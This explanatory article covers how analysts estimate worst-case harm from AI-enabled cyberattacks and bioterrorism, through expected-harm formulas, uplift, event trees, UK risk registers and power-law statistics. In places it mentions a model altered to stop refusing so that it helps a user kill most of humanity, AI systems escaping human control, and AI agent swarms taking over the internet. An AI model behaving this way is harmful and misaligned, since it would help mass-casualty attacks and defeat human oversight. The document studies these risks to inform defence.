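# Worst-case misuse of AI in cyberattacks and biological attacks, and how the harm is estimated

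## Worst cases, probabilities and expected harm

Misuse of artificial intelligence (AI) is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm, whether by a single person, a criminal group or a state. The worst cases researchers discuss are cyberattacks that cost billions of dollars and biological attacks that kill thousands or millions of people. The NotPetya worm of 2017 cost companies around the world billions of dollars without AI, but nobody has yet used AI to cause harm on the largest scale that researchers warn about. Analysts therefore estimate the size and likelihood of such harm by extrapolating from past disasters, building risk models, questioning experts and testing AI systems. Their estimates differ in what they measure as well as in size. For example, a figure of 100 billion dollars may be the loss from one hypothetical disaster or the average annual loss over many possible years.

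### The dispute over doomsday scenarios

Public argument about the subject relies mostly on scenarios, but even a vivid scenario doesn't show how likely or typical it is. In *Here's how we're all going to die* (2026), the economics writer Noah Smith imagined an angry sixteen-year-old in 2029 who asks a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, to help him destroy the human race. Someone has already modified the model so that it no longer refuses such requests. The plan works, about nine people in ten die, and the survivors cannot sustain civilization. Smith then estimated "off the top of my head" that there is about a 10% chance that AI-enabled bioterrorism brings down civilization, and about a 30% chance that it causes "truly world-changing levels of destruction".

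Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security firm SentinelOne and a member of OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, dismisses doomsday scenarios in general. "I think they're sci-fi," he said in the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk*, referring to the industry's warnings, not to Smith's story. He added that such scenarios help AI companies recruit.

Neither man showed a calculation. Smith's percentages cover AI-enabled bioterrorism as a whole, but his story describes only one route to it, and each detail he added made the story less probable, though easier to picture. He also didn't say what period the percentages applied to. A 10% chance is about 1% a year if spread evenly over ten years, and about 0.2% a year over fifty, so readers can't compare his figure with the yearly risk of a natural pandemic without assuming a period.

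People in the AI industry use p(doom) as shorthand for a best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI developer Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, in a post reproduced in Smith's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (2026). His estimate covers more than misuse, since he also worries about AI systems escaping human control. Axios found no scientific way to determine such odds. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, made a similar criticism in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, saying that people must be able to prove or disprove a scientific claim.

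The biologist Claus Wilke, who has designed viruses by computer, disagrees with Smith. According to the extracts in *AI-engineered superviruses probably aren't going to kill us all any time soon*, Wilke accepts that an AI-designed agent might one day kill a few hundred or a few thousand people, but he is "quite confident" that for another few decades nobody need worry about one that kills millions. His main reason is a trade-off between how lethal a virus is and how easily it spreads, which he thinks AI could not get around without long and expensive experiments. Jason Kaelber, who works on AI-accelerated bioengineering, takes a position between Smith's and Wilke's in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (2026). He believes that AI tools already let moderately skilled people change existing viruses in dangerous ways, but that the tools cannot invent viruses from nothing and attackers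 would still need supplies. He thinks that dismissals like Wilke's encourage complacency.

Much of this disagreement is about biology. Some of it arises because people use different kinds of numbers to describe the same danger, and definitions can at least resolve that part.

### Four kinds of number

An illustrative worst case is a scenario near the extreme of what its author thinks plausible, presented without claiming that it is likely. Smith's story is one example, although he went on to give odds for the wider danger. The Los Angeles Times also reported a warning by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that within months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet and do billions of dollars in damage. *AI could possibly end humanity* (Broad and Metz, 2026) includes an older example, that a single gallon of anthrax, "if suitably distributed", could end human life.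 That claim depends on the anthrax being suitably distributed, which has not happened.

An upper bound is a figure that the harm will not exceed, supported by an argument that nothing worse could occur. A scenario does not supply that argument, and few published worst cases are bounds in this sense. Wilke came close to offering one when he doubted, citing his trade-off, that an AI-designed virus could do more damage than COVID-19. Evidence can also limit estimates of how often attacks happen rather than how much harm they do. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that the lack of biological attacks in recent years sets an upper bound on estimates of that risk.

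A high percentile is a point in a distribution, which is a set of possible losses with a probability for each. If the 95th percentile of yearly losses is 1 billion dollars, losses stay at or below 1 billion dollars in about 95 years out of 100. Murray and colleagues at SaferAI want risk models to produce similar claims, such as a given probability that yearly cyber damage exceeds a given sum. The tail of a distribution is the rare, very large outcomes at its far end.

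Expected harm is the average loss per year, calculated by multiplying each possible loss by its probability and adding the results. Suppose an attack costing $100 billion has a 1% chance of happening each year, and there are no other losses. The expected harm is $1 billion a year. But the loss is zero in about 99 years out of 100 and $100 billion in the other, so the 95th percentile of annual losses is zero.

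A second invented case, with more than one possible loss, separates the numbers further.

| Loss in the year | Probability | Contribution to expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | $0 |
| $1 billion | 9% | $90 million |
| $10 billion | 0.9% | $90 million |
| $100 billion | 0.1% | $100 million |

Expected harm is now 280 million dollars a year. The 95th percentile is 1 billion dollars and the 99.5th is 10 billion. The worst case in the table is a loss of 100 billion dollars, more than 350 times the expected harm. This is not necessarily an upper bound, because whoever drew up the table may have left out larger losses. If the chance of the 100 billion dollar loss triples to 0.3%, and the chance of a year without loss falls by the same amount, expected harm rises to 480 million dollars but both percentiles stay the same, so an analyst who reported only the percentiles would miss the change.

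Percentiles cause another confusion because analysts use them both for variation from year to year and for their own uncertainty. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) adopts an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about 500 billion dollars a year, with a 90% interval from 100 billion to 1 trillion. The upper figure reflects how hard it is to measure the cost of a typical year, and an exceptionally bad year might cost more. Murray and colleagues make the same distinction when they question experts. The intervals they collect express each expert's uncertainty about a quantity and exclude its natural variation.

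Expected harm lets people compare rare disasters with common losses. When the imagined loss is vast, though, the result depends almost entirely on a probability that nobody can check. If a collapse killed nine-tenths of 8.3 billion people, as in Smith's story, a 10% chance of it would mean about 750 million expected deaths. If the chance were a thousand times smaller, the figure would still be about 750,000. Other industries seldom use one such average to set limits on risk. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) observe in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that limits defined by several pairs of likelihood and severity seem much more common than limits defined by a single pair.

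### Attempts, success and harm

Risk modellers usually build expected harm from three factors:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × probability of success × harm per success

Anterola and colleagues apply this formula to each type of attack separately and then add the results. Murray and colleagues split the first factor into the number of people who would try and the number of attempts each of them makes, because AI might both draw in new attackers and speed up existing ones.

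To estimate how much harm AI adds, the modeller calculates expected harm with AI and without it, and subtracts. Suppose that without AI, criminals attempt a type of attack 20 times a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs 500 million dollars. Expected harm is 200 million dollars a year. With AI, they make 30 attempts, 3% succeed, and each success costs the same, so expected harm is 450 million. The difference of 250 million is the marginal risk, meaning the risk that AI adds. The extra attempts alone would have added 100 million dollars, and so would the higher success rate alone. The remaining 50 million is added because the extra attempts also succeed at the higher rate.

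The same calculation can be used to estimate deaths. In *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) estimates that the yearly probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0% under certain assumptions about what AI could teach people. He equates this increase to 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, although in nearly all years none of those deaths would occur.

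A change in any of the factors comes from uplift, the amount by which an AI system raises a person's ability to do a task compared with the tools that person would otherwise have. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), the companion paper to the SaferAI method, distinguishes efficacy uplift (a higher chance that an attack succeeds), volume uplift (more attacks) and target uplift (the ability to attack larger and better-defended victims). Researchers can measure uplift directly by having people attempt a task with and without AI, but such studies are expensive and soon out of date. Murray and colleagues therefore rely mainly on benchmarks, standard sets of test tasks for AI systems, and ask experts what a given score would mean for each factor.

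The comparison in the definition matters because a person without a chatbot still has search engines and textbooks, and a person without the newest model may have last year's. Kapoor and Bommasani (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, made this comparison central to the debate about models that anyone can download. They proposed judging such models by their marginal risk relative to existing technologies, and found the research of the time insufficient to establish that risk for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Small marginal risks from individual releases can add up to a large one. Ten successive models that each raise expected harm by 10% over the model before would multiply it by about 2.6.

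Uplift also depends on who receives it. *AI designs genomes from scratch & outperforms virologists at lab work*, an interview with Richard Moulange, describes the chance of success as an S-shaped curve that rises with expertise, with the largest boost from AI going to people in the middle, who have real skill but still room to improve. In an invented example, AI raises the chance of success from 1.8% to 4.7% for a beginner, from 50% to 73% for a moderately skilled person and from 98.2% to 99.3% for an expert. The moderately skilled person gains by far the most percentage points, but beginners may be far more numerous. If a thousand beginners and ten moderately skilled people each made one attempt, AI would add about 29 successes among the beginners and about two among the moderately skilled.

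Amodei's concern rests on the number of attempts. In an essay quoted in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, he argued that renting a powerful AI gives intelligence to malicious but otherwise average people, that there may be many of them, and that sooner or later one will act. His conclusion still requires a non-negligible probability of success. Transformer noted that such warnings rest on limited evidence, because no AI-enabled biological attack has yet taken place.

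### Probability built from steps

An unprecedented attack has no track record from which to estimate its chance of success, so modellers divide it into steps and estimate each one. When every step is necessary, the probabilities multiply. For example, if five steps have chances of 90%, 80%, 50%, 50% and 5%, the attack has a 0.9% chance of success. If AI makes the first step certain, the total rises only to 1%. Even if AI makes the first four steps certain, the total cannot pass 5%, because the attack cannot be more likely to succeed than its hardest step. If AI instead raises the hardest step from 5% to 50%, with the others unchanged, the total rises from 0.9% to 9%.

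Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, explained why the probabilities of each step are multiplied when he told Scripps News that in building a virus, if one piece is out of place, "the whole thing collapses". Progress can be uneven across the steps, as Kaelber's account of protein design shows. In 2022 about one in a thousand computer-designed proteins bound to their intended target, and by 2025 about half did. He thinks this suggests that small teams can now do what used to need large ones. The gain at that step is about 500-fold, but the gain for a whole project is much smaller if production and testing fail as often as before.

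Some steps in an attack can be done in more than one way. An intruder may get into a network by deceiving an employee or by exploiting a flaw in its software. If two routes have independent chances of success p and q, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q). If one route works 30% of the time and the other 20%, that chance is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8, or 44%. A defence that completely blocks the first route still leaves the intruder a 20% chance. A modeller who overlooks a route will underestimate the chance that the attack succeeds.

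If each attempt has a 0.9% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts is about 60%.

All of these calculations assume independence, which is their weak point, because attackers who are good at one task tend to be good at others. Suppose an attack needs four steps and attackers succeed at each step 30% of the time on average. Multiplying the four probabilities gives a 0.8% chance of completing the attack. But if a quarter of the attackers are experts who succeed at each step 90% of the time, and the rest succeed only 10% of the time, the average at each step is still 30%, but about 16% of attackers complete all four. That is about twenty times the simple estimate, and nearly all of the successes come from experts. When attackers need only one of several routes to work, correlation lowers their chance of success. With two routes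 at 30% each, the chance that at least one works would be 51% if they were independent, but it is 39% in this mixed population, because people who fail at one route mostly fail at the other too.

The remedy is to estimate the probability of each step given that the attacker has completed the earlier ones. In the example, attackers who complete the first step have a 70% chance at the second, not 30%, because most of them are experts. Anterola and colleagues define their probabilities this way, but they concede that their model does not adjust them for the type of attacker and leaves out correlation between stages. AI could strengthen that correlation, since a model that helps a beginner with one step may well help with the next. Safeguards could also strengthen it, to the attacker's disadvantage, if a single refusal or detection stops the whole plan.

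The analyst also chooses how many steps to divide an attack into. Ten steps with an 80% chance of success each give an overall chance of 11%, and someone who wants a reassuring answer can keep adding steps until the overall chance looks negligible. Murray and colleagues prefer steps small enough for an expert to estimate, but they warn that dividing an attack finely can miss ways of succeeding that an expert would have considered when judging the attack as a whole. They leave out steps that an attacker could skip.

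### Three kinds of threshold

Companies and lawmakers turn these estimates into rules by setting thresholds. A harm threshold is the amount of damage at which a law or policy treats an outcome as catastrophic. In California and New York, for example, it is 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which an AI model's developer promises stronger safeguards. A risk threshold is the highest combination of probability and size of harm that someone judges acceptable. American aviation rules, for example, allow failures that would prevent safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours.

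Only the risk threshold includes a probability. AI developers nevertheless work mainly with capability, which *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes as their common proxy for risk. Koessler and colleagues recommend that, for now, companies base decisions about a model primarily on its capabilities, because risk estimates are still too unreliable. They also recommend that companies define risk thresholds and use them to help set capability thresholds.

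## Government planning for epidemics and bioterrorism

Governments were planning for epidemics and biological attacks of unknown size well before AI became a concern. British officials describe one severe but plausible version of each emergency, an illustrative worst case, and ask public bodies to prepare for it. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) built a computer model that assigned probabilities to many possible biological attacks and combined them with estimates of the harm to calculate a form of expected harm. The British public mistook a planning figure for a forecast, and American reviewers of the DHS model objected that terrorists, unlike earthquakes, react to the defences they see.

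### The reasonable worst case

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the public version of an internal assessment of the most serious risks facing the country. It lists 87 risks and eight linked scenarios, from floods to attacks on a NATO ally. For each risk, officials write a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines as the worst plausible version of the risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. The department responsible for a risk drafts and scores its scenario, and panels of outside experts then challenge the result. In an internal description of the method, later published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), officials asked for scenarios that were "challenging yet plausible" and listed a lack of evidence among the obstacles to assessing a risk. This obstacle is a particular problem for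 events that have never happened.

Officials score likelihood in five bands, from below 0.2% to above 25%, and impact from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic). The impact score depends on the most severe consequences across seven areas, including human welfare, the economy and essential services. Likelihood means the chance of the event within five years for accidents and natural hazards, but within two years for malicious acts, because those threats change faster. The same band can therefore represent different yearly risks. A 5–25% chance over five years is about 1% to 6% a year, while the same chance over two years is about 2.5% to 13% a year. Events that differ in severity can also get the same impact score. For example, a national power outage and a pandemic that makes half the population ill both score 5.

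For the pandemic scenario, officials drew on the influenza pandemics of the twentieth century. They assumed that up to 50% of the population could fall ill, in waves lasting 15 weeks, and that up to 2.5% of those who fell ill could die. In a population of 60 million, that means up to 30 million ill and 750,000 dead. They also assumed that up to 4% of the sick, or 1.2 million people, could need hospital care, a quarter of them in critical care.

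In one of the planning documents released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, officials warned that combining the figures for illness and death could mislead, since a pandemic was relatively unlikely to reach the top of both ranges. They still advised planners to use 750,000, but did not present it as an upper bound. Another UK Covid-19 Inquiry document states that there is no known link between how easily influenza spreads and how severe it is, so a much worse pandemic is possible. This gives little support, at least for influenza, to the trade-off between lethality and spread on which Claus Wilke based his confidence about AI-designed viruses. The 750,000 figure also left out the effects of vaccines, drugs and every other response, because officials could not predict how well these would work against an unknown strain.

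Officials counted four influenza pandemics in about a hundred years (1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009) and arrived at a best estimate of 3–4% a year, according to planning guidance in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry evidence. That is about 14–18% over five years, within the 5–25% band that the government now gives for a pandemic. Multiplying 3–4% by the worst-case toll of 750,000 deaths would give 22,500 to 30,000 expected deaths a year, which is far too high because the four pandemics include mild ones as well as severe ones.

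### Swine flu and the figure of 65,000

Doctors confirmed the first two British cases of swine flu, a new H1N1 influenza, on 27 April 2009. In July the government published planning assumptions under which up to 30% of the population would fall ill and up to 0.35% of those who fell ill would die, or roughly 65,000 people in a population of about 61 million. The lower end of the published range was about 3,100 deaths. Newspapers led with the larger number, and many readers took it to mean that the government expected 65,000 people to die. Officials cut the worst-case figure to 19,000 in September and to 1,000 in October. By March 2010 the UK had recorded 457 deaths.

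The worst case was about 140 times the recorded death toll. It assumed 350 deaths per 100,000 cases, more than 13 times the estimated rate in England up to early November, which was about 26 per 100,000. If the English rate held for the whole country and the whole pandemic, the worst case also assumed about ten times as many cases as occurred. Severity is hard to judge early in an outbreak because doctors see the sickest patients first and miss many mild cases.

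A single mild pandemic can't show whether 65,000 deaths was a sensible planning figure. As a forecast, the figure would have failed badly, but a worst case should exceed the actual toll nearly every time. Its main defect was that it came without a probability. Readers could not tell whether 65,000 deaths had a chance of one in five or one in a thousand, and it was natural to assume one in five.

Dame Deirdre Hine, a former chief medical officer for Wales, led the official review of the UK's response to the 2009 influenza pandemic. According to the government's publication notice, the review made 28 recommendations, aimed at a more proportionate response, better handling of scientific advice and clearer communication with the public. In *The 2009 Influenza Pandemic* (Hine, 2010), she also discussed the older figure of 750,000 deaths. She asked the government's chief scientific adviser to convene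 a group to review how officials calculated planning scenarios, but did not say what the right number would be. The *UK Influenza Pandemic Preparedness Strategy 2011* (UK government, 2011) kept the assumptions of 50% illness and 2.5% mortality.

### Later criticism and the 2026 register

The House of Lords Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning (2021), in *Preparing for Extreme Risks*, criticised the UK's whole risk-planning system as centralised and opaque. It also criticised officials for looking only two years ahead and for treating risks as separate events, although one disaster often causes another. The Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, published in July 2024, concluded that the UK had prepared for the wrong pandemic because planners had concentrated on influenza. It recommended that the government stop relying on single reasonable worst-case scenarios. The Inquiry also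 found that planners had thought more about coping with a disease than about stopping its spread. Their use of these scenarios may have encouraged this, because a scenario that leaves out countermeasures gives planners a number of deaths to prepare for but doesn't show how many they could prevent.

The government has since kept the method but changed its time frames, scenarios and wording. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2020* (2020) assessed every kind of risk over two years, whereas officials now assess non-malicious risks over five. They have replaced influenza with "disease X", a pandemic caused by a pathogen nobody has yet identified, and the guide states that more or fewer than half the population could fall ill. They have also added the linked scenarios and published a separate analysis of slow-moving dangers. Their wording has become more careful too. The UK government's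 *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025), which covers health emergencies in more detail, states that its worst-case scenarios are not predictions. But the main pandemic entry is still a single scenario, and its scores don't show how likely 100,000 deaths are compared with 750,000.

Cyber risks take up more of the UK's 2026 National Risk Register than before. It has new entries for attacks on water infrastructure, attacks on data infrastructure, and a widespread digital failure like the global IT outage of July 2024. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* also reports a new entry for an attack on police systems, and says some of the new scenarios could in theory cause mass casualties.

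The UK government's *Smaller scale CBRN attacks* (2023) groups biological attacks with chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. It describes a targeted release and a larger, widespread one, and judges that the larger could have catastrophic impacts, but gives no number of deaths for either.

AI has no scenario of its own among these emergencies. The UK government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) instead covers it with 25 other chronic risks, which are long-term challenges that build up over years. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis pointed to that classification when a member of parliament asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. Departments must now show how chronic risks such as AI worsen the emergencies they assess. The guide gives the example of cyberattacks, where AI can automate the launch of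 attacks, make them faster and lower the barrier to entry, but it does not quantify the effect. AI can therefore raise the score of an existing scenario, but nobody outside government can see by how much, and a small rise within a wide band would leave the score unchanged.

### The American probability tree

In April 2004 President George W. Bush ordered regular assessments of the biological weapons threat to guide biodefence spending. DHS completed its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment in January 2006 and published the report, much of it classified, that October. It ranked 28 biological agents by risk, 27 of them natural and one engineered.

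The model was an event tree, a diagram in which each branch is one way events could unfold. Its 16 stages ran from how often a terrorist group would begin an attack, through the choice of target and agent and the acquisition and release of the agent, to the possibility of further attacks. Intelligence analysts and experts on biological weapons estimated how likely each branch was. A computer multiplied the probabilities along every path, took the deaths, illness and economic damage for that path from separate models, and added up the results for each agent. DHS borrowed the technique from studies of nuclear reactor safety, where the stages are events such as a failed pump or a stuck valve.

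DHS then expressed each agent's result as a percentage of the total risk from all the agents. An agent with a score of 20 accounted for a fifth of the total, whether that total was ten expected deaths a year or ten thousand.

The Department of Homeland Security had also asked the National Research Council, the arm of the National Academies that advises the US government, to review the method. In 2008, the council's committee advised the department not to base decisions on the assessment until it had corrected the faults.

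### An attacker who adapts

The committee's main objection was that DHS had treated terrorists' choices as chance events. Unlike an earthquake, a terrorist may switch to another city because the first has strengthened its buildings. The probability that an attacker chooses a given course of action should therefore be "an output of analysis, not an input".

Estimates that treat terrorists' choice of target as fixed can overstate the benefit of spending on protection. In a hypothetical case, terrorists can attack site A, where a successful attack would kill 1,000 people, or site B, where it would kill 500. Either attack has a 50% chance of success. Experts think there is an 80% chance that the terrorists choose A and a 20% chance that they choose B. If they attack, the expected number of deaths is 450, of which 400 come from A. The government then protects A so well that an attack there has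 only a 5% chance of success. If the experts' probabilities stay fixed, expected deaths fall to 90, a reduction of four-fifths. But if the terrorists respond by switching to B, expected deaths are 250, so the protection prevents 200 expected deaths rather than 360.

The same reasoning applies to safeguards on AI. If one developer's model refuses to help, an attacker can try another, so an estimate that doesn't account for switching will exaggerate the benefit of the refusal.

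In *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008), five members of the committee illustrated the objection with the attacks of 11 September 2001. They argued that experts using the DHS method beforehand would have given small probabilities to the choice of the World Trade Center as the target and of aircraft as the weapon. Multiplying these together and then by the number of deaths would have made the risk look insignificant. The example is less convincing than the objection itself, because any single plot picked out afterwards would have looked improbable among thousands of possible ones. If terrorists were certain to carry out one of a thousand equally likely plots, each of which would kill 3,000 people, each plot would contribute only three expected deaths, but the total would still be 3,000. A tree that covers the possible plots can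 therefore still capture the total risk, but its estimates will be wrong if its probabilities stay fixed when they should change in response to defences.

The committee proposed three replacements, all of which calculate the attacker's choices from his goals. The first was a decision model in which terrorists and the government both choose their actions, and chance determines only matters such as whether an attack succeeds. In the second, the government invests in defences, the attacker observes them and picks his best option, and the government then responds with what it has. The third was based on game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what an opponent does, and varied the consequences at random.

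### The department's reply

In its technical review of a draft of the committee's report, DHS (2008) said that the intelligence analysts had already considered terrorists' aims and abilities when they estimated the probabilities. It also argued that the committee's alternatives amounted to worst-case planning, because they assumed an attacker who always knew which choices would do the most harm. According to DHS, biological attacks involve many steps with unintuitive effects, and even the US government, after a decade of modelling, could not always predict the consequences. DHS said that a realistic model would need data on what the terrorists believed an attack would achieve, and that no such data existed.

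This is a good objection to the alternatives, but it doesn't justify fixed probabilities. In the example above, expected deaths would be 90 if terrorists didn't notice the new protection at A, and 250 if they noticed it and knew the death toll at each site. The true figure is probably in between and depends on what the attackers know. The analysts' estimates may well have reflected terrorists' thinking in 2006, but they also reflected the defences of 2006, which the assessment was meant to help the government change.

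DHS also commissioned Detlof von Winterfeldt and Barry Ezell to poll specialists in risk analysis. According to DHS, the poll and the published literature showed that using expert probabilities and event trees for terrorism was at best reasonable and at worst open to scientific debate. *Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis* (Parnell, Smith and Moxley, 2009) still disagreed, arguing that methods that work for natural and engineering hazards do not work for opponents who watch and adapt.

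The committee and DHS also disagreed about the numbers. The committee found that DHS's models of contagious disease needed data that did not exist for any agent on the list, and so gave an illusion of precision. DHS replied that the committee had examined a model proposed for 2008, and that the 2006 assessment had used models of this type for only six of the 28 agents. The committee also reported mathematical errors that had corrupted the results. DHS admitted one, in the calculation of repeated attacks, but said it disappeared when the results were divided by the total. It also pointed to a simpler analysis, run in parallel, that had confirmed 75% to 80% of the rankings. Outsiders could not settle most of these disputes because the assessment was secret.

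DHS divided each agent's risk by the total, but the committee wanted to see the actual probabilities and consequences. DHS answered that the White House had asked for relative risks, and that restoring the original figures would take the push of a button. Relative risks are enough to rank agents against one another, but they don't help in deciding how much to spend on biological defence overall, and they can't show whether the danger is growing. If AI doubled the probability of every attack in the tree, each agent's share of the total would stay the same.

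The committee also thought it needlessly complicated to ask experts for a range for each probability, since a single number would give the same average result. DHS defended the ranges because they showed leaders how uncertain the ranking was. Both points are sound. If an expert thinks a probability is equally likely to be 1% or 9%, using 5% gives the same expected harm, provided the other estimates do not depend on it. But ranking agents on single numbers makes the list look much more certain than it is.

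### After the dispute

DHS continued the assessment after the criticism. In its *Comments Relative to the National Research Council Report* (2008), it promised to adopt the recommendations it found credible, substantiated and actionable. It said it had already extended the 2008 edition to cover indirect economic losses and harm to farming and the environment. Under a 2007 presidential order, it also built an integrated assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear terrorism. A 2011 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, lists both assessments, so the integrated one supplemented the biological one at first.

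Planners made limited use of DHS's risk assessments. GAO's *Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Risk Assessments* examined 12 plans for responding to such attacks and found that DHS had used its assessments directly in two, where planners thought them more accurate than the department's earlier assumptions. Officials said the assessments had supplied background information for seven others. The biological assessment helped guide the choice of research. According to a later GAO report, a government laboratory gave priority to gaps in knowledge about agents that were highly uncertain and had a large effect on the estimated consequences. By 2018, the laboratory's results had updated the data on eight agents.

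### What planners can use

The reasonable worst case is useful for decisions about capacity. A hospital service planning for 1.2 million patients can work out how many more beds and staff it would need without knowing how likely such a pandemic is. But whether closing the whole gap would be worth the money depends on how often the extra beds would be needed, which the scenario doesn't show. Hine faced this problem with the worst case of 750,000 deaths. She left ministers to decide whether to pay for full preparation, and they could not use the scenario to compare that spending with other ways of saving lives.

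A probability tree is designed to compare options, such as vaccines against two different diseases, and it shows which missing facts would change the answer most. It is least reliable for predicting what a new defence will achieve, because attackers may change their behaviour in response. One remedy is to run the calculation twice, once assuming that attackers carry on as before and once assuming that they switch to their best remaining option. In the example of the two sites, protecting A saves lives in both runs, so a planner could recommend it without knowing how attackers would respond, provided the smaller of the two benefits justified the cost.

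## Estimating rare disasters from past ones

Officials who write worst-case scenarios or build probability trees rely heavily on judgement. Statisticians can instead estimate the chance of a disaster larger than any on record by measuring how quickly events become rarer as they get larger, and assuming that the pattern continues. Cirillo and Taleb point out in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020) that Dutch engineers used methods of this kind to design dams and dykes, because a dyke has to withstand the highest sea levels.

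Small events can obscure the pattern among large ones, so analysts usually choose a cut-off and fit a curve only to the events above it.

### Power-law tails

One common choice of curve is the power law:

P(X > x) = (x/m)^(−a)

Here X is the size of an event, such as the number of deaths in an attack, and m is the cut-off. P(X > x) is the probability that an event at or above the cut-off is larger than x. The exponent a determines how quickly large events become rare, and a smaller a means a heavier tail.

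Suppose that a is 1.4 and the cut-off is 10 deaths. Since 10^1.4 is about 25, about one in 25 of the attacks that kill at least 10 people will kill more than 100, and one in 630 will kill more than 1,000. An event ten times larger is about 25 times rarer at any starting size, which lets the analyst extend the curve beyond the largest event on record.

The average size of an event also depends on a. Events ten times as large are 10^a times rarer. If a is 1.4, each tenfold range of sizes adds about 40% as much to the average as the range below it, so the average is finite, at 35 deaths in this example. If a is 1, every range adds the same amount, and if a is below 1, each range adds more than the last, so the average is infinite in both cases.

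The invented table of yearly losses that illustrated expected harm follows a power law with a equal to 1, because the chance of reaching a given loss falls tenfold each time the loss grows tenfold. If the pattern continues from $100 billion to $1 trillion, expected harm rises from $280 million to $370 million a year, and every further tenfold step adds $90 million. When a is 1 or less, the average of any actual list of losses is still finite, but it keeps jumping as new record losses occur, so it is a poor guide to future losses.

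### Another attack on the scale of 11 September

The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people. In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2013) asked whether an attack of that size was a statistical outlier. They used the RAND-MIPT database, which lists 13,274 deadly terrorist attacks worldwide from 1968 to 2007 and records 2,749 deaths in New York on 11 September. They removed the New York attack before fitting their curves. The largest remaining event was the August 2007 truck bombings in Sinjar, Iraq, which killed about 500 people.

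Above a cut-off of 10 deaths, a power law with a equal to 1.4 fitted the data well. Clauset and Woodard give the exponent as 2.4 because they write the law for the probability of each exact size, which adds one. They included a simple version of the calculation as a check. The New York death toll was about 275 times the cut-off, and 275^1.4 is about 2,600, so roughly one in 2,600 attacks that kill at least 10 people should be at least that deadly. The database contained 994 attacks above the cut-off, so the expected number on the scale of 11 September was 994/2,600, or 0.38, and the chance of at least one was 1 − e^(−0.38), or about 32%.

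This version treats the exponent as known exactly. For their main estimates, Clauset and Woodard drew a new list of attacks at random from the old one, allowing repeats, then refitted the curve and recalculated the chance. They did this 10,000 times and averaged the results. They also tried two other curves consistent with the data, the stretched exponential and the log-normal, in which the logarithm of an event's size follows a bell curve. Both eventually fall faster than a power law.

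| Curve fitted to the tail | Chance of at least one such attack, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Log-normal | 11% | 6–17% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 12–27% |
| Power law, cut-off fixed at 10 deaths | 30% | 20–41% |
| Power law, cut-off re-estimated each time | 35% | 18–67% |

Clauset and Woodard estimated an 11–35% chance of at least one terrorist attack as deadly as 9/11 in the 40 years from 1968 to 2007, and concluded that 9/11 was not a statistical outlier. That range covers only the central estimates from the different curves they fitted to the data, and the uncertainty intervals around those estimates run from 6% to 67%. Spread evenly over 40 years, 11–35% is about 0.3% to 1.1% a year. These figures are the probability of an attack killing at least a fixed number of people, so they don't give a worst case or an expected loss.

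Other datasets and subsets gave quite different estimates. A second database, with a broader definition of terrorism, gave 53% (interval 12% to 85%). For attacks in economically developed countries alone, the estimate was 3% when the procedure set the cut-off and 23% when Clauset and Woodard fixed it at 10 deaths. They put the chance of a chemical or biological attack on this scale at 2.3% (interval 0% to 8.5%), because such attacks had been rare at every size.

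They then forecast the chance of at least one attack on the scale of 11 September in 2012–2021. If the world continued to have about 2,000 deadly attacks a year, as in 2007, the chance was 19–46%, depending on the curve. With 400 attacks a year it fell to 4–12%, and with 10,000 it rose to 64–94%. The middle forecast gave a better than even chance of no such attack, so a decade without one would not refute it.

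The journal published the paper with comments from other statisticians. According to Paddock (2013), in *Editorial*, the statisticians questioned how best to model extreme events, and whether terrorist attacks are independent and follow a single distribution. Clauset and Woodard had assumed that one unchanging process produced all the world's attacks. They thought this assumption was reasonable for a global record of a few decades, but unlikely to hold in the long term.

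### Deaths from epidemics

Epidemics may have a much heavier tail than terrorism. Cirillo and Taleb collected 72 epidemics that each killed more than 1,000 people, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to the first months of COVID-19. The median death toll was 76,000, but the average was 4.9 million because of a few very large epidemics such as the Black Death, which they put at 137.5 million deaths. For epidemics above about 200,000 deaths, they estimated an exponent equivalent to a ≈ 0.62. At that value, an epidemic ten times larger is only about four times rarer, and the theoretical average is infinite.

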